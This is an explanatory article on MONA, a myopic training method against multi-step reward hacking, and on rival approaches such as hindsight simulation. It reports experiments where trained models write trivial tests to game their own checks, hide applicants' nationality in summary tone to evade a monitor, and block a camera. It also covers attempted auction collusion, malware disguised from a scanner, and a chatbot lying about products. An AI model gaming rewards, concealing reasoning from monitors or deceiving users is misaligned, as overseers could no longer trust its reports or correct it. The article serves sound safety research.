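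The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate that approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If the planner describes the reporting job so attractively that the overseer values it at 4, the job's total rises to 5 and exceeds the address list's. Turner's argument about planners that search for an evaluator's mistakes therefore applies to each individual step. MONA removes the further incentive to use one step to make the overseer easier to fool at the next.

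### Tests that are easy to pass

The team ran three experiments, each designed to allow a multi-step hack. In all three, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model, solved small programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup represents work such as research or complex software, where people may have to rely on the agent to help define success.

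Ordinary training had produced blatant hacking after about 500 steps. Asked to sort a list of numbers, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function, which took eight more characters and so incurred a penalty of 0.016 points, at 0.002 per character. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

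The ordinary model scored higher than the MONA model when each was graded by its own tests, but lower on a separate set of good tests that the researchers had held back. Both models tried hacking strategies during training, but MONA gave no extra reward to the step that wrote an easy test.

MONA didn't reward thorough tests either. The model kept writing fairly varied ones, including sentences of several words and strings of spaces, presumably because it already did so before training and had no incentive to stop. A model that started out writing poor tests would need an overseer who rated their coverage.

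The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, the model was already too good at such problems to improve, so it learned nothing new with MONA, though it still learned to hack with ordinary training. The researchers think the instruction affected training in subtle ways.

In the second step, the model could also use a single-step hack, which was to write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged such programs because they are long, but MONA itself did nothing to prevent them.

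### Loans and a hidden nationality

In the second experiment, Gemini first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications and labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and the rest English. Nationality therefore always predicted the label, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

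A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model came close to that limit. Ordinary training took the model well past it, while its summaries almost never triggered the monitor.

To find out how, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and changed nothing else. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her summary was favorable when the application listed her as Welsh, citing her very low debt-to-income ratio, but cautionary when it listed her as English, citing her very little disposable income.

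A mistake in one run is evidence that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still didn't mention it and still encoded it in the tone. They think Gemini's earlier training had already made it reluctant to discuss nationality openly, so it rarely tried to and found the hidden method first. If they are right, a developer could get hidden reasoning without ever penalising open reasoning.

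To check whether the model was coordinating the two steps, the researchers gave its summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let the copy make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the summaries were swaying whichever model read them. Later the trained model pulled ahead, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate the two steps. MONA prevented both effects, because the result of the decision never counted towards the summary's reward.

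### Blocking the camera

The third experiment is a toy problem with longer sequences of actions. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. If the honest route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the honest route and 1.80 for the hack.

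The researchers worked out the best policy for an agent that pushes in only one box, and used the value of each position under that policy as the approval. This simulates an overseer with perfect foresight about the intended task. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. With long horizons it learned to block the camera.

They repeated the comparison using a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from DeepMind's released data. Ordinary training ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and an intended behaviour rate of 7.7%, while MONA ended with rates of 0% and 99.9%.

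These results might only mean that a short-sighted agent never finds the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started MONA training from a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. This is the best evidence in the paper that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from finding the hack. The evidence comes from three runs in a very small world, with an overseer who knows exactly what the agent should do.

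When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with fairly large errors, it performed strongly without hacking over a range of horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than with very inaccurate approval.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher bidding limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did try to collude, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 when their limit was high and 0.01 when it was low. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the experiment showed no difference between the two training methods.

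### Choosing the step and the horizon

Designers can also choose something between MONA and ordinary training. In the M-step version, training scores an action by the rewards of the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end of them:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M + approval

When M is 1, this is MONA, and when M equals the length of the task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. M sets a fixed cut-off, whereas a low γ makes later rewards fade gradually. For example, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its size when γ is 0.9, but it is ignored when M is 3.

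When M exceeds 1, rewards beyond the cut-off can still influence an action indirectly. Suppose M is 2. The first action's score includes the reward at step 2, which depends on what the agent does there. Training has shaped the agent's behaviour at step 2 with the reward at step 3, so that reward also influences the first action. Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect as hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

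In the camera world, a longer horizon generally improved performance and made hacking more likely, though this doesn't always hold. The paper's appendix gives a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. A short-sighted agent can also complete the first part of a long hack by accident and then be close enough to exploit it. If the delivery planner takes over the lateness report for innocent reasons, moving the cut-off may then be a single-step hack. For this reason, the team couldn't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hack, even with perfect training.

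How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes. The researchers tested this by replacing the two solid boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varying how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In practice, nobody knows the length of the shortest hack, so designers would have to use a low estimate.

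The size of a step matters just as much. The paper recommends making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. It is easy to meet both limits with a weak agent. For a strongly superhuman agent, a safe step might be very short, and the team doesn't know how short.

Shah suggested that an agent operating a computer might take about 100 clicks or similar actions per step. He expected such an agent to recover from an overseer's ordinary lapses. For example, if she carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the task is to book a table, she can see at the next step that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back.

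This arrangement is harder to use for longer tasks. An agent that issues a command every five seconds issues about 120,000 in a week, or about 1,200 steps of 100 commands each. An overseer with too many steps to rate will want to put more commands in each step. But a bigger step can contain more of a plan, and a step that launches a program or instructs other agents can have effects long after it ends. A step could even commit the agent's future selves to a course of action, so that a single approved step would again contain a multi-step strategy. One sceptic doubts that developers can divide the most valuable work into small pieces, and expects them to train on tasks lasting a year or more.

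Byrnes objects that the length of training needn't limit how far ahead an agent plans. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan even though he is too young to have been rewarded for anything he did 30 years earlier. Shah accepts that this could happen but doesn't think it dooms the approach. The example is most persuasive for agents that choose plans by imagining their consequences, the kind Byrnes expects developers to build.

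### What developers would give up

MONA nearly always lowers the measured score, because ordinary training maximizes that score and MONA doesn't. It would also be unlikely to find anything like AlphaGo's Move 37. Whether this is a loss depends on how much developers trust the score. In the programming experiment, MONA scored lower but produced better programs.

The method can let an agent do better than its overseer could. Suppose the approval equals the value an expert would get by continuing from the next state. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the agent never does worse than the expert and may do better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, and also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the value of continuing with that policy. Nobody has such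 exact approvals for important work, so the proofs establish only that the short horizon by itself doesn't prevent excellent performance.

One commenter asked why developers shouldn't drop the agent and let the overseer choose the actions. The loan task provides a partial answer, because the agent improved with training even though it and the monitor started as the same model. But some of the feedback came from outside the monitor, including whether each loan decision was right.

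The MONA paper notes that MONA is close to the usual training of chat models on ratings of single replies. MONA adds the option of optimizing over a few steps of real reward before relying on approval. It also asks raters to predict what a step will lead to, whereas many raters now just say which reply they prefer. Because the methods are similar, MONA shares the known faults of training on ratings. It can't cure sycophancy, for instance, because a flattering reply is a single step. But the similarity also means that MONA would be familiar to developers, who would be choosing not to move from single replies to long-horizon training.

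In 2025 the team advised against using MONA on that year's systems. Developers could still detect most reward hacking and patch it before it did serious harm, so better monitoring was an easier first response. The paper argues that this will stop working. In its example, an agent learns to make money from ransoms by sending phishing emails with malicious code attached. A simple scanner catches the code, but if developers penalize the agent in training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the ransom adds nothing to the email's score because it arrives many steps later, so the agent gains nothing by disguising the code. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since both select for whatever survives.

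Shah thought that developers could use MONA in production almost immediately, since it had been about as hard to run as ordinary training, though good approvals would be harder to supply in a real deployment. Nobody knew how much it would reduce performance. A critic saw little point in researching it ahead of time, arguing that developers would shorten the horizon on their own if long-horizon training caused visible trouble, and wouldn't make sacrifices to prevent trouble they couldn't see.

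Shah answered with a case in between. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The company would see the resulting bugs and fix them one by one, without tracing them to the training. If it also tried an agent trained with MONA, it would notice that this agent's code caused fewer bugs. He added that a company that first tried MONA in the middle of a crisis would probably do it badly, because giving useful approval takes practice. The critic found this plausible, but would rather give up the same amount of performance to use weaker models where possible and tighter controls. Both positions depend on how much performance MONA loses, which only tests on realistic work can measure.

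### Whether the advice to wait still holds

The advice depended on people catching reward hacking before it did much harm, and by late 2026 that looked less likely. Rogero reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and may cheat more severely when stuck. Hu, Ward and colleagues note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that leading developers' own reports describe reward hacking in their newest models, and that some hacks have caused real incidents.

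One of these was an unauthorised cyberattack by an OpenAI system on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such behaviour follows from rewarding an agent for its mission and penalising only the violations that an imperfect monitor detects. Suppose, for example, that breaking a rule earns an extra 10 points, the monitor catches 20% of violations and the penalty is 30 points. Breaking the rule then gains the agent 4 points on average. If more training teaches the agent to get caught only 5% of the time, the gain rises to 8.5 points. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

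MONA would break this link when the 10 points arrive in later steps, as in the phishing example. It wouldn't help when the violation is rewarded immediately, as it is in many of the hacks that researchers find. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. In both, the learned scorer's ratings kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark improved and then declined. The models also learned some of the same tricks in both, such as stacking several questions in one reply, so a shorter horizon would not have removed those tricks. The paper also notes that models trained only on the next turn tend to improve that turn but make the overall conversation worse.

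Hu and colleagues propose a newer alternative to MONA that keeps the long horizon and the monitor, but doesn't penalise the hacks that the monitor detects. They confine whatever the model learns from those hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented both the hacks that the monitor could detect and those it couldn't, and the model still learned the task. Their method needs a monitor that catches at least some hacks, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody catches.

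Developers' training practices have so far given less support to MONA's warning. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems. He said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, not years, and that he expected models trained this way to grab short-term rewards rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. But a week still allows many steps, and the hacks in the programming and loan experiments took only two steps.

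No leading developer appears to have announced a model trained with MONA. Shah said the core team had moved on to other projects, and he hoped others would test it on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. Heath, an independent researcher, has since made the camera experiment easier for others to run, and has rerun it with overseers that had to learn what to approve instead of the perfect overseer.

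## 2025–2026: How much the approval signal may depend on outcomes

The overseer in the original camera experiment already knew the value of every position. Most overseers have to work out the value of a step, and the obvious way is to look at what it leads to. Approval is outcome-dependent if it uses what happens after the step, either in reality or in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, from having the overseer forecast everything herself to having her wait for the real results. They generally expect more dependence on outcomes to produce higher measured rewards and more strategies that people can't understand.

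### Six ways to decide what a step is worth

Suppose the delivery planner can take one of three steps in week one (all figures invented). Cleaning up the address list is worth 4 later, whoever carries on the work. Collecting GPS traces from the trucks is worth 6 if the planner uses them to redesign the routes, but nothing if the overseer has to carry on alone, because she can't analyse them. Taking over the lateness report saves her time worth 1, or adds 12 to the measured score if somebody later moves the cut-off for late parcels. The six methods would give these approvals:

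| How the overseer sets her approval | Address list | GPS traces | Lateness report |
|---|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| She predicts how useful the step will be to the planner | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| She relies on a more powerful predictor | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| She finishes the task in a simulator | 4 | 0 | 1 or 12 |
| The planner finishes the task in a simulator | 4 | 6 | 1 or 12 |
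| The planner finishes the task in the real world | 4 | 6 | 12 |

An overseer who predicts how she would finish the task approves only of steps that she could follow up herself. This is one of the safest methods and also the most restrictive. The planner can still mislead her about the current step, but it gains nothing by preparing for a plan that she would never carry out.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the step will be if the planner continues, without watching what it does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than making and executing one, so the planner gets credit for the GPS traces as long as she can see why it would want them. The main MONA experiments used this kind of approval. Such approval gives the planner one more thing to exaggerate, because her rating depends on what she thinks it will do with the traces. Farquhar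 and colleagues allow the planner to explain a step before she rates it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

A research team or another powerful predictor can help the overseer decide whether to approve steps that she couldn't evaluate alone. But if the predictor predicts that the planner will move the cut-off, it may tell her only that the measured score will rise by 12.

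If she finishes the task in a simulator, she won't knowingly carry out a hack, but she may complete one by accident. Suppose the planner's report template sets the cut-off at 9 p.m. instead of 6 p.m. If she doesn't change the default, the simulated record improves, and the planner earns 12 for taking over the report. This gives the planner an incentive to start a hack and nudge her into completing it. Her own forecast is equally restrictive about the GPS traces but avoids this problem.

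A planner that finishes the task in the simulator can move the cut-off itself. If the simulator is perfect, the planner's incentives are much the same as under ordinary reinforcement learning. An incomplete simulator can be safer. For example, if it models roads and trucks but not the report, the planner gains nothing from moving the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues remark that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

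Finally, the overseer can wait until the planner finishes the real task, observe the reward, and do the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. The one-step horizon then makes no difference. This is the extreme case of the end-of-episode approval that Ngo criticised in 2020.

As a modest compromise, Shah recommended letting the overseer of an agent that operates a computer see the screen that each step produces before she rates the step. He thought this was safe and would prevent silly mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link. The compromise fits the paper's incentive diagram, in which approval can depend on the state that the step leads to.

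### A forecast accurate enough to reward a hack

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. The MONA paper describes a hypothetical overseer who uses such a market to approve summaries in the loan task.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the loan decision turns out to be right. If the summary is neutral, the contract should trade at about 70 cents, because cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time. If the agent has hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, traders who notice will pay close to $1. An overseer who uses the price as her approval then rewards the hidden signal without knowing it exists.

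The traders correctly forecast how the decision would score, and nobody has lied to her. The paper describes this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when people hired to do a job have different interests from their employer. The traders profit from an accurate forecast whether or not they tell her why the score will be high.

The market sets its price before the agent makes the decision, so no later state affects the approval. Theorem 3.1 therefore still applies, but the agent learns the hack anyway. Forbidding the overseer to observe consequences isn't enough if she can see a forecast containing the same information. The approval in the main experiments seems to have been safe partly because the rater couldn't forecast that well.

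When Farquhar and colleagues announced MONA, they listed a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval, along with large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research. A commenter objected that traders might correctly guess that the agent's steps would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome, without understanding how. The reply accepted that, with a market, one could no longer say that individual humans understood the strategy. A research team might do better than a market if the overseer also asked the team to explain how the agent would earn its reward.

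The announcement ruled out step scores that developers derive from results. This excludes scorers like the one in the 2024 mathematics experiments, which was trained on whether continued solutions were correct.

### Letting a frozen model finish the task

The team tested one form of outcome-dependent approval in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a copy of Gemini that stayed fixed during training read it and accepted or rejected the applicant. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The horizon was still one step, and the agent's own later decision didn't affect the summary's approval, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with its future self.

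Hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated their nationality swap, the score changed. It didn't change when the approval came from a language model that only rated the summary.

A discouraging summary makes almost any reader less willing to lend, so the frozen model didn't have to learn a code. The agent didn't need to do much. In one summary from ordinary training in the main experiment, it called credit history "hugely relevant" and pointed out that it was missing, although the applicant, a veterinary technician, earned $52,310 and spent $47,721. None of the applications included a credit history, so the agent could mention this whenever a rejection would score better.

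This kind of approval may also undervalue honest summaries. In a separate test, the team gave the MONA agent's neutral summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, whose decisions earned only about half as much as the MONA agent's. The agent had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries, and approval based on a frozen model can't reflect that.

The experiment is the paper's evidence about overseers who finish the task in a simulator, and it uses the frozen model, an old version of Gemini, as the overseer. A careful loan officer might be harder to sway. The result also depends on a faulty score, because the researchers built the data so that using nationality raised the score. If the labels had depended only on cash flow, the agent would have gained nothing by conveying nationality, and the same procedure would have rewarded clear accounts of income and expenses.

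One member of the MONA project had earlier proposed a related method, incremental steering. A strong model writes the next step, a weaker model completes the task from there, and training rewards the strong model for the result. He thought this might tie training more closely to real results than MONA does, but would need more data. He also thought the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack. Another commenter pointed out that the weaker model would have to reject bad intermediate goals very reliably. In the loan task, even a change of tone was enough to sway the frozen model.

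### An overseer that learns what to approve

Heath studied a different kind of imperfect overseer in the camera world. He trained two simple classifiers on moves from recorded episodes. For each move, one estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 70% and 20% would get 0.5. In some runs he also calibrated the classifiers by adjusting their probabilities to match how often each kind of behaviour occurred.

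This overseer learns from the outcomes of past episodes but doesn't see the outcome of the move it is rating. Its safety depends on its training labels, which in Heath's case recorded whether the agent had hacked. If he had trained a classifier to predict the measured reward instead, it would probably have favoured blocking the camera, because that leads to the highest reward. Correct labels are easy to supply in a world of 16 squares, but developers would use MONA because they couldn't identify every hack.

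| Source of the training signal | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| Exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| Best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from DeepMind's released data. The last row is Heath's best run with a learned overseer, which used 512 training examples, calibrated classifiers and a one-step horizon. The agent in that run avoided hacking but didn't complete the task in about 88% of episodes. Its average true score was −0.36, while an agent that used all 50 moves without pushing in a box would score −0.5.

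The most likely explanation is that the agent had barely begun to learn. It had about 1/650 of the training that the agents in DeepMind's data had. If each training step is one move, its 1,536 steps amount to only about 30 full-length episodes. The hack requires blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that can rarely do the simple task is unlikely to discover the hack. Ordinary training might not have produced hacking in so few steps either.

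The approval may also have been too poor to teach the agent anything. Heath raises this possibility, and his comparison can't rule it out because the runs differ in both the overseer and the amount of training. A fairer test would train the agent with exact approval for the same small number of steps, or with the learned overseer for a million steps. Heath recommends the longer runs and says they might produce competent behaviour or bring back hacking. Most of his results also come from a single run per configuration.

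Heath concludes that the main problem now is to build learned overseers that keep enough foresight to be useful. That may be true, but so far his study mainly provides the software for testing it. He deferred both simulator methods on DeepMind's list to later work.

If an overseer keeps learning from results, its approval could gradually come to depend on outcomes again. In the discussion of MONA, one commenter suggested that a trusted, weaker model could make the decisions, take advice from a stronger model and learn over time which advice worked. Another participant replied that a weaker model trained to solve the task would learn to accept all of the stronger model's advice, and so would no longer restrain it. The two then discussed training the weaker model only a little, but had no principled way to say how much training would be safe.

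### Showing raters simulated consequences

Other researchers have argued for giving raters more information about outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the trouble with human feedback arises because raters have to guess an answer's consequences, and the answer itself can influence that guess. They propose hindsight simulation, which shows raters plausible consequences before asking for a rating.

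They distinguish two ways of estimating the value of a conversation to the user:

foresight value = E[utility], using the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[utility], using a world model's beliefs about the facts

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a chatbot persuades her that one model is 90% likely to be suitable, her foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the lie scores higher than the honest answer, which scores 0. Under an accurate world model, the lie scores −1. Even under a poor world model that puts the chance of 8K at 30%, the lie scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still lower than the honest answer.

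The chatbot can't improve that −0.4 by being more persuasive, as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model can still make errors, but the chatbot's words don't affect them. Liang and colleagues therefore claim that the method works even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI system's own world model.

In their main experiment, a chatbot could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer decided what to buy, if anything, and a large language model playing the customer rated the service. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, a small and now very old model, with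 ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but bad purchases. In one example, the chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had 8K resolution. Training with hindsight also helped in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

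Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly newer model on 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
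| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so their immediate approval did not reveal that one chatbot was misleading them. This is a serious problem for any method, including MONA, that relies on approval given before the outcomes are known.

Training with hindsight clearly reduced false claims to shoppers, but the evidence that it reduces sycophancy in general is weaker. On a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the effect was small, with a score of 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Average accuracy on tests for invented facts changed more. It was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight.

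### Choosing between an informed rater and an independent one

Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight makes the feedback more accurate. Suppose raters see N steps of consequences after the conversation. The difference they measure between two assistants can then be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But every extra step gives a multi-step hack, such as the lateness-report scheme, more time to succeed. The proof assumes that raters know how much they value each result, and a planner that can change the records undermines that assumption.

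In reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a single-step hack, and that curing it with hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again. For future superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to keep approval based on foresight and to use other methods against single-step hacks, such as having AI assist the overseer.

Despite this disagreement, in both experiments a simulated reader acts on the agent's text, and facts that the text can't change then determine the score. Hindsight helped the shoppers because the score measured what they wanted, while the frozen model in the loan task brought hacking back because the score rewarded using nationality. The chatbot also couldn't change a television's resolution, but an agent with access to a company's systems can change the records that a rater will later see.

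Seeing a simulated month could help the delivery company's overseer. She would correct the 9 she gave to the weak but persuasively written plan and see the merits of the opaque schedule she rated 2. But if the simulation reported the drivers' log instead of the parcels that reached customers, the logging change would look best, with its gain of 15 points. She must therefore decide whether to trust the measure of results more than her own forecast. More information makes her harder to impress, but it also leads her to reward the planner for steering towards whatever the measure records.

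In its broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind favours giving overseers less information about outcomes. It hopes that overseers will approve of plans that lead to good outcomes for reasons they understand. It accepts that a highly powerful agent could still exploit their approval, and that myopic training reduces performance. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term effects.

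No experiment has yet compared the two approaches on a task where an agent can gain both by flattering the rater and by setting up a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues left testing their six methods in a realistic setting and finding the best balance between safety and creativity to future work.
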